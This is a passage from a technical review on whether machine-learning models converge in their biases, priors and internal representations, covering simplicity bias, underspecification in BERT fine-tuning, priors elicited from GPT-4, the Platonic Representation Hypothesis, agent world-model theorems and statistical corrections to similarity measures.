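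ReLU networks are also biased toward something closer to smoothness than to short program length. In one task, a network was given a list of whole numbers and had to determine whether the remainder of their sum, after division by M, fell in the lower half of the possible values. A ReLU network learned this for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones, because the right answer changes too often as the sum grows. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions. A one-line program can compute any of them, so all three rules are simple in Solomonoff's sense. What counts as simple therefore depends on the network, just as it depended on the choice of universal computer.

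Many networks in use have a similar bias. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular because their bias suits real data. A later study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), supports this for images. It searched for the best activation function for each kind of task, and the one it found for images was nearly identical to ReLU and its close relative GELU. For tables of data, predicting numerical values and small algorithmic tasks, it found functions that worked better and had a bias toward more complexity. So developers who work on similar problems are likely to settle on similar biases, but a learner built for different problems may be better off with a different one.

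### Are bigger models more biased toward simplicity?

Scale alone might make learners more alike if larger models had a stronger simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) endorses the idea that they do, but it does so while discussing other people's work and does not test the idea.

Experiments on random weights give little support to the idea that larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues found that widening a network had no effect on the complexity of its functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to express every function, adding parameters should hardly change P(f), because the bound depends on the network only through a and b. Calculations for infinitely wide networks also closely matched the results for the small tanh networks. These results concern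 the bias before training, and larger models could still acquire a stronger one as they learn. That is harder to measure because, as *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out, many of the older measures work only on carefully controlled datasets.

A network can also move to a more complex solution without any change in its bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the preferred rule is the one with the lowest total of the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to describe the data once the rule is known. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per example for the data, while a more complex but more accurate rule takes 1,100 bits, plus 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut has the lower total below 2,500 examples, and the more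 complex rule has the lower total above that. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut takes 600 bits and the complex rule 1,200, while with 10,000 examples they take 5,100 and 2,100.

On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that as training data increased, neural networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the same order as an ideal compressor. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so a larger model may well end up with less simple solutions than a smaller one. Plentiful data should help convergence, because learners with somewhat different biases should all eventually reach the better rule. However, two learners with the same bias can disagree because one was trained on less data.

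### Same training, different generalisation

A shared bias doesn't guarantee that two runs of the same training will agree. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the classic demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pre-trained model and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer differed.

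On new sentences similar to their training examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two models gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 per cent on sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not imply that the doctors saw the manager.

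The models also made many of the same errors. None of the 100 got more than 4 per cent of the passive sentences right. They wrongly labelled "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers", for instance. On the familiar test, all 100 gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of 9,815 questions, though some of the answer keys were arguably wrong. The models seem to have shared a tendency to rely on overlapping words but differed in how far they got beyond it.

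*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes shortcut learning from underspecification. If a shortcut is the best predictor on the training data, every run should learn it. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. In underspecified problems, several solutions fit the data equally well and chance determines which one a run learns, so models fail in different ways.

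Its simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 and D = 10 just as well as β = 0.45 and D = 4. With the first pair, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 12 per cent. In the paper's own simulations, fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

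The same thing happened with real genetic data. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure for a mainly British population, choosing differently each time among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The predictors did about equally well on other British people. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on British people (rank correlation 0.135).

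Later work on BERT suggests that the differences between runs are not superficial. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) says a 2022 study of the same 100 models found that those that used grammar and those that relied on overlapping words lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and the larger model varied more. For the smaller model, most of the variation in test scores came from the particular test questions, and the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.21 percentage points. For the larger one it was 2.08, which is about 100 times the variance. This is one task, and the larger BERT was known to be unstable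 in fine-tuning, so the result hardly establishes that variation grows with size, though it is evidence against assuming that size removes it.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and today's leading models easily handle test sentences about doctors visiting lawyers. Any remaining differences between runs of these models should show up on stranger inputs. The compression account gives a rough idea of where to look. Near the point where the shortcut and the better rule compress the data equally well, small accidents of training could decide which one a model learns. Far beyond that point, runs should agree. Consistent with this account, McCoy and colleagues suggested using training data that cover more kinds of sentence, or models with stronger inductive biases.

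### The priors that a language model shows in use

A trained language model also has something like a prior when it answers questions. To predict how long a 40-year-old man will live, for example, it has to rely on some estimate of how long men usually live. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) recovered such priors from GPT-4 with a method that psychologists use on people.

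Researchers told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. If it answered 78, they picked a random age between 1 and 78, presented this as the age of a new man, and asked again. They ran 100 such chains of 12 steps each. Suppose the model draws its answer h from the posterior p(h | d), where d is the age it has been given, and the experimenters draw the next age from p(d | h). Alternating between these two draws is a standard way to sample from the joint distribution p(h)p(d | h), so after enough steps the answers follow the prior p(h), whatever age the chain began with.

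For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film takings and cake baking times, the most common values in GPT-4's priors matched those from experiments on people. The clearest difference was in the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate because they have modern lifespans in mind. GPT-4's answers were more realistic. The comparisons were by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

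GPT-4's prior for a coin's chance of heads is harder to interpret. At each step, GPT-4 was given ten flips and estimated how many of the next 100 would be heads. The chains drifted toward 0 or 100 per cent, as they do with people. This could mean that GPT-4's prior puts most weight on heavily biased coins, but a model without such a prior would produce the same drift if it just repeated the frequency of heads in the ten flips. Once all ten flips landed heads, it would answer 100, and every later flip in that chain would also be heads.

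Zhu and Griffiths checked one set of priors against GPT-4's other answers, which gave fairly weak confirmation. They used the chains to find GPT-4's expectations about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, then asked it about new samples. When the protein switched the gene on, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior predicted these answers slightly better than one with a uniform prior (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). When the protein switched the gene off, the correlation was clearly higher with the recovered prior (0.79 against 0.72), but the typical error was slightly larger.

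The method assumes that the model updates on what it reads in the prompt at least approximately by Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests whether a model predicts from examples using the same prior it gives when asked directly, and whether its predictions then change as Bayes' rule requires. It repeatedly fits a simple formula, such as a straight line, to the model's predictions, which gives a distribution for the formula's parameters before and after the model sees any examples. This only works if the model's predictions roughly follow such a formula. A model that fails either check may still give consistent answers at the end of a chain, but those answers would not be a prior in the sense used for Ana and Ben.

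Zhu and Griffiths tested only GPT-4, so their results don't establish that different models have the same priors. The results still give some reason to expect similar ones. If training on human writing gives a model roughly human expectations about lifespans and cakes, other models trained on similar text should have them too. Parikh's census of one-word answers also suggests a resemblance, though it recorded only each model's top answer. Two models could both give 78 as the most likely age at death and still assign different probabilities to reaching 100. Running the same chains on several models would show whether their priors differ in this way.

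## Why might capable models come to represent the world alike?

GPT-4's priors about lifespans and cakes resemble people's, perhaps because both learned from the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a model's internal activity. It proposes that networks with different designs, training data and objectives are coming to share one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events behind them are the objects.

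### Joining two networks together

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) tested whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a simple "stitching layer", and trained only that layer. If the combined network works well, the first network's representation must contain the information the second one needs, in a form that the stitching layer can convert. The combined network still performed well when one network had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

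*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) names two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, a huge number of networks perform well but differ widely in their internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the world that produced the data.

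Stitching can also succeed when the representations differ. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers from very different depths of small image networks and still got high accuracy, as long as the sending layer came later in its network than the receiving layer did. They suspect that the stitching layer produced a different input from the one the receiving network normally gets, and that this input led to similar answers.

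### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues used a measure that needs no extra training, the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For a model f and an item i, let S_f(i) be the k items whose representations are closest to that of i. The score for two models f and g is the average over all items of

|S_f(i) ∩ S_g(i)| / k,

which is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2:

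| Item | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat, jellyfish | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Cat | dog, jellyfish | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Jellyfish | boat, cat | boat, car | 0.5 |
| Boat | jellyfish, car | jellyfish, car | 1 |
| Car | boat, jellyfish | cat, dog | 0 |

The average is 0.5, the score expected from two models that pick neighbours at random, because each item has only four possible neighbours and each model picks two. A score of 0.5 here is therefore not evidence of similarity. With n items and k neighbours picked for each, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, it is about 0.01.

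The score ignores how far apart distant items are. Huh and colleagues think this hardly matters, since nobody needs to know exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. But they report that a standard measure using all the distances, which they tried first, showed only a very weak trend. The trend became clearer as they looked at fewer neighbours. Their evidence therefore mainly concerns which items models place close together, rather than the overall layout.

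### The two main experiments

Huh and colleagues tested 78 image models on 19 classification tasks. They counted a model as solving a task if it scored at least 80 per cent of the best model's result. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and compared how the models in each group represented 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while those that solved few varied more.

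These groups may have differed in more than capability. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks of the same design, each trained on a different image collection, and some of those collections were synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably do badly on tasks with photographs, and may also represent photographs in an unusual way. Unusual training data could therefore explain both the low capability and the low similarity.

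The other experiment compared language models with image models. The researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the image models and the images' captions to the language models, then measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models. They tested every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The image model CLIP, which learns from captions, was more similar to the language models than other image models were, but became less so after fine-tuning on image classification.

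The similarity rose with capability but reached only about 0.16 out of 1, so even the most similar pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. This is about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers, but keeping the best of many pairs raises the score even for unrelated models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the findings on such technical grounds. Huh and colleagues found the trend when they averaged a language model's activity over the whole caption, but no strong signal when they used only the activity at its end. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a real difference.

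### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will work. A network that only has to tell dogs from cars can do so by detecting wheels, but one that also has to name breeds and judge whether a dog is angry needs to represent much more. Adding a task can never increase the number of representations that work. However, infinitely many may remain, just as infinitely many curves can still fit a set of data points after another point is added. The argument also assumes that the models must do largely the same tasks.

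Even models that do the same tasks equally well can have different nearest neighbours. Suppose two networks represent animals by size and by how dangerous they are. The first uses a much wider range of numbers for size, and the second for danger. Later layers can correct for the scaling, so both networks can do any task that depends on size and danger. But the nearest neighbour of a shark might be a dolphin in the first network and a viper in the second.

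Huh and colleagues' *capacity hypothesis* is that bigger models are more likely to share a representation. If one representation is best for a given objective, two small models may be unable to express it and learn different ones instead, while two large models can both learn it. This assumes that there is a single best representation and that training finds it. Huh and colleagues also note that the models must have the same training objective, or different objectives with similar optima.

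In *Contextures* (2025), Zhai, Yang and colleagues explain why the objective matters. In their theory, a model learns a representation from the association between its input and a *context*, such as an image's label or a distorted copy of the image. The best representation with d dimensions captures the d features of the input that carry the most information about the context. A larger model gets closer to those features, so two large models with the same context should learn the same features, though possibly scaled differently, as in the shark example. If their contexts differ, making them larger could bring them closer to different features. Contexts vary a lot in practice. In his doctoral thesis, also called *Contextures* (2025), Zhai lists examples including the opening words of a text for a GPT model and a noisy copy of the image for some image generators. He also asks whether the convergence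 that Huh and colleagues reported is universal.

Larger models also have more ways to fit the same data, which should make them less alike. Huh and colleagues reply that networks tend toward simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow. But the experiments on random weights gave little support to the claim about size, and they showed that what counts as simple depends on the network's design. Two large networks with different designs could therefore each find a solution that is simple for that design, and the solutions could still differ.

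### A case where convergence is provable

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which learners trained on images and learners trained on text must converge. This world is a sequence of separate events, such as lightning and thunder. Each kind of event has exactly one image and one text, and no two kinds share either.

A *contrastive learner* sees pairs of observations and has to tell which pairs came from nearby moments. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of the two observations on their own. The other pairs are independent draws, so they consist of a and b with probability P(a)P(b). If a share q of all pairs are nearby ones, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a pair is nearby:

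qP(a, b) / ((1 − q)P(a)P(b)).

The logarithm of these odds is

log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log[q / (1 − q)].

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. It is zero when a and b are independent. If lightning and thunder each make up 10 per cent of observations, and 5 per cent of nearby pairs are lightning and thunder in that order, their PMI is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. The second term is the same for every pair.

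The learner assigns a vector f(a) to each observation and uses the dot product f(a)·f(b) as its estimate of the log odds. The best possible estimate is the true value, so a perfectly trained learner has

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant.

This requires enough data and a set of vectors with these dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that such a set exists if the co-occurrence probabilities are smooth enough.

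Now suppose another learner sees only text. Because images and texts both match events one to one, the text for lightning appears near the text for thunder just as often as the image of lightning appears near the image of thunder. The PMI is the same in both cases, so the two learners end up with the same similarities between events, up to a constant, although neither has seen the other's data.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea with colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the pointwise mutual information of each pair to arrange the colours in space. They then arranged 20 colour words according to a language model's representations. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

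### Where the proof stops applying

The result fails if different events have the same description. Suppose sparrows, ostriches and gardens each make up 10 per cent of observations. Sparrow and garden form 4 per cent of nearby pairs, and ostrich and garden form 0.1 per cent. An image learner learns a PMI of about 1.4 for sparrows and gardens and −2.3 for ostriches and gardens. If the text uses "bird" for both animals, a text learner learns a single PMI of about 0.7 for birds and gardens. More text of the same kind will not help it distinguish sparrows from ostriches.

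A one-to-one match also requires images and texts to record events equally often, but people write about unusual events disproportionately often. The proof covers only certain contrastive learners, while the language models in the experiment learned by predicting the next piece of text. Huh and colleagues cite other studies in which predictive models also learn co-occurrence, but this is weaker support than a proof.

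"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" accepts that models cannot fully converge if their inputs contain different information. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper suggests that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. In line with this, longer and more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of image models.

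They also expect less convergence between specialised systems. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may benefit from shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. Researchers may also cause some of the convergence, because they often try to imitate human abilities and choose methods that suit available chips. If so, models could become more alike even if there are other good ways to represent the world.

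It is also unclear what "reality" means in the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading fits the proof better, since PMI describes only which things occur together. The PMI of lightning and thunder is the same in either order, so it cannot show that lightning causes thunder rather than the reverse.

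### What an agent has to know

A *selection theorem* shows what an agent must have learned, given how well it performs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a decision in an environment of causally connected variables. Someone intervenes on the variables and tells the agent what has changed, as when a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain drug. If the agent makes the best decision after every such intervention and every random mixture of interventions, its decisions reveal the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its success.

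An agent's decisions can reveal the probability it acts on. Suppose an agent bets on whether a machine is faulty. An experimenter tells it that someone broke the machine with probability m and otherwise left it alone. If a fraction p of untouched machines are faulty, the total chance of a fault is m + (1 − m)p. The best bet changes when that chance reaches 50 per cent. An agent that changes its bet at m = 0.375 must act as if p = 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

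The theorem covers almost all environments, except for some with very finely tuned probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they reveal an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not change the environment, but expect the result to extend to cases where it does.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules never change. The agent can pursue any goal with up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to another state. The agent's choices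 then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the agent might push a sticky door many times, aiming for it to open either on at most 60 per cent of the pushes or on more than 60 per cent. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. Repeating this with other percentages shows where its choice changes, which gives an estimate of how often the door opens. If the door really opens on 70 per cent of pushes and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as a perfect agent.

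The result requires an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step may reveal nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

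### Having a model and having the same model

Two agents can both satisfy these theorems and still have different models of the world, for instance by disagreeing about rare events. If a door opens once in 10,000 pushes, the formula allows a perfect agent with n = 101 an error of 0.0014, which is 14 times the true probability. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, but not how the agent stores the model or whether it uses it to plan.

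Agents can also agree about everything they have seen and disagree about what would happen after a change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect patients' blood pressure and recovery. They construct two causal models that match all of this knowledge. Under both models, the better treatment for ordinary patients is B. But the models disagree about patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Their equations give these chances of a good outcome:

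| Patients | Causal model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Either | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's result, which assumes an agent that makes good decisions after every intervention, including this one. An agent with the wrong model would fail on patients who take the second drug. So the more kinds of change two agents can handle, the less their models can differ, though they can still differ on changes that neither agent has had to handle.

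*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that two agents must have matching representations if they meet strict conditions. Both must do almost perfectly on the same family of yes-or-no bets about the future. The bets must test every distinction that matters, and neither agent may remember any distinction that the bets don't require. This last condition is demanding, because large networks may well store more than they need. Even then, the agents need not assign the same probabilities, because an agent that gives an event a 60 per cent chance and one that gives it 90 per cent will both bet on it.

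The match that Nayebi proves is also only "up to relabelling", meaning the agents group the same histories together but may represent each group in any way. Relabelling can change all the distances between the groups, so two agents that meet every condition could still have a mutual nearest-neighbour score no better than chance.

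## How much representational convergence survives better measurement?

The most similar language and image models that Huh and colleagues tested scored about 0.16 out of 1. To interpret that score, we need to know what two unrelated models would score and whether that baseline rises with model size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbic found that larger models can score higher even when their representations are no more alike, because they have more layers and wider ones.

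### Wide layers

Suppose one model describes each of n inputs with d₁ numbers, another describes it with d₂ numbers, and the two descriptions are unrelated. To look for a relationship, take one number from each model, measure their covariance across the inputs, and repeat this for every such pair. With unlimited inputs, every covariance would be zero. With n inputs, each one misses zero slightly. If the numbers within each model are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1). There are d₁d₂ pairs, so the expected total is

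d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

The errors can't cancel out, because squares are never negative.

Measures of overall layout depend on totals like this. The most common is CKA (centred kernel alignment), which checks on a scale from 0 to 1 whether two models agree about how similar every pair of inputs is. It divides the total by a similar quantity for each model on its own, which leaves a chance score of roughly d/n for two models of width d. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average score when the inputs are paired at random:

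√(r₁r₂) / (n − 1),

where r₁ and r₂ are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their representations vary much. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models with an effective dimension of 50 would score 0.05 on average, and two with an effective dimension of 500 would score 0.49.

The nearest-neighbour score mostly avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours (k) and 1,024 items (n), so the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, for models of any width.

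### Many layers

Like Huh and colleagues, researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond. Models with L₁ and L₂ layers offer M = L₁L₂ comparisons. If the chance scores have mean μ and typical spread σ, the highest score for unrelated models is on average at most

μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, which raises √(log M) by about a tenth. The effect therefore grows slowly, and it is weaker still in real models because adjacent layers resemble each other. But deeper models are usually wider too, so each comparison also starts from a higher baseline. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers with random noise, the highest CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

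### Shuffling the captions

Null correction handles both problems by measuring the chance score directly. The researchers shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and record the highest score. Every layer gets the same shuffle, which preserves the resemblance between adjacent layers. A few hundred shuffles show what these two models would score by chance. The threshold τ is the score that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time, and the corrected score is

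max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the score with the right captions. If s = 0.40 and τ = 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and their captions, as in the original study. Some representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability.

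| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarity of every pair of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole layout, after rotating one model's to fit the other's | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | Which ten items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.45 is above zero, but Brbic and her colleagues saw no systematic rise in corrected CKA with model size. They also tried a version of CKA that depends mainly on distances between very close items, and it showed no similarity after correction. So the models increasingly agreed on which items were close together but not on how close they were. Brbic told EPFL that what matters is "who is near whom". She and her colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one,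 because models that share an overall layout must also share the same neighbours, but not the reverse.

### Near and far, relations and distances

The nearest-neighbour score looks only at nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at all items and depends on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure, built from *minimum spanning trees*, that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances.

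A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the smallest total length of links. To build one, link the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair that already has a path between them. Here is an invented example with four items:

| Pair | Distance in the image model | Distance in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 2 | 3 |
| Car and boat | 4 | 5 |
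| Dog and car | 8 | 9 |
| Cat and car | 9 | 8 |
| Dog and boat | 10 | 7 |
| Cat and boat | 11 | 6 |

Both trees link dog to cat and car to boat. To connect the animals to the vehicles, the image model's tree links dog to car, and the language model's tree links cat to boat. The trees share two of their three links, so the score is 0.67, even though every distance differs between the two models. With n items, unrelated trees share 2/n of their links on average, which is 0.5 for four items and 0.002 for 1,024.

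You and colleagues measured this overlap on the same kind of data, with null correction. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. They then required the models to agree on distances as well. Each shared neighbour or link now counted only

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are the two models' distances after rescaling and t is the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the link counts 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01.

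At these three tolerances, the nearest-neighbour score kept 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 per cent of its original value. The tree score fell slightly faster, to 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 per cent. Part of this fall is inevitable, because a stricter formula penalises any mismatch more. Both scores also rose less steeply with model size as the tolerance shrank, which is more informative. The pattern was the same for video and text. You et al. conclude that the important difference is between relations and distances, and that shared relations extend across the whole collection.

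The evidence for shared distances is weak, but the tree is also weaker evidence about the whole collection than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example, both shared links are of this kind, and the trees differ in the only link that connects the two groups. Shi and colleagues found that links between nearest neighbours made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

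### Stronger and weaker tests

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if any two models that pass it must also pass the other. The tests therefore form a *lattice*, in which some tests are stronger than others and some can't be compared.

In the strongest form of agreement, two models agree on every distance. In a weaker form, they agree only on the order of the distances, so if dog and cat are closer together than car and boat in one model, they are in the other too. This guarantees the same neighbours and the same tree. Sharing only neighbours or only a tree is weaker still, and neither implies the other. The Platonic hypothesis corresponds to the strongest form, since the idealised learners in its proof agree on all distances, but the main evidence for it is agreement on neighbours,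 one of the weaker forms.

The lattice explains how several of the findings can all be true, but Shi and colleagues also challenge one of them. When researchers correct the highest score across many pairs of layers, the threshold τ depends on the pair with the highest chance score, even if a different pair has the highest real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40. Their corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.25, so the score now falls with model size instead of rising.

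Something similar happened in real model families. Correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of each network, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign in all four families.

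They conclude that whether representations converge in overall layout remains an open question. That seems right, though their explanation is incomplete. They predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the highest score would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but this correction also reversed it. They also had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend.

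Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing representations, and this step can change the neighbour result. When Shi and colleagues skipped it for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and the nearest-neighbour score went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend reversed too. This is one model family at one depth, but it shows that a trend can survive null correction and still depend on a minor choice of method.

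Shi and colleagues tested whether models disagree on distances only because they use different scales. For 136 pairs of models, they converted one model's squared distances into the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line typically explained only about a tenth of a per cent more of the mismatch, so the models differ in the order of their distances as well as in scale.

### Atoms, galaxies and simulated worlds

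Captions describe their pictures, so some agreement between vision and language models is unsurprising. Scientific models offer a different test. Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that they clustered by training data on familiar inputs. They also found that the more accurately a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model, Meta's UMA. Models that read molecules as text partly agreed with models that receive atomic positions. For proteins, sequence models and structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as in the best cases for small molecules.

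The trend with accuracy is less convincing than it looks from the number of models. The test materials came from OMat24, a collection that was part of the training data for UMA and many of the other models. Training on it could make a model both more accurate on these materials and more similar to UMA. The scores were also not null-corrected, as Shi and colleagues point out. This probably matters little for comparisons that used 50,000 structures, because the chance score shrinks as the sample grows. It matters more for small molecules, where the trend comes from 1,000 structures and a global measure. The model MACE-OFF was an exception to that trend, since it predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other good models.

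Different methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kinds of model. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged representations over whole structures and found that some versions of a model called Orb V3 strongly resemble the MACE models. Shi and colleagues contrast this with work by Li and Walsh (2026), who compared single atoms and found almost no overlap between the neighbours in Orb V3 and MACE. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a projection that maps seven such models into one space, where all of them show the same periodic organisation of the elements. A successful mapping shows that the models hold related information, but not that their original distances or neighbours match.

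Results from astronomy support the Aristotelian version more clearly. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues compared eleven families of models on galaxy images and on spectra, which record how a galaxy's light is spread over wavelengths. They fine-tuned none of the models on astronomical data. The better a model's representations revealed physical quantities such as a galaxy's mass, the more it agreed with other models about which galaxies were close neighbours, even when one model was given images and the other spectra. Agreement measured by CKA showed no such relationship.

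*World models* predict what will happen after an action, so they have to represent change as well as appearance. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or pushing an object. The predictors had the same design but took input from different fixed vision models. Li and colleagues compared each predictor's neighbours with those of a reference predictor that planned well.

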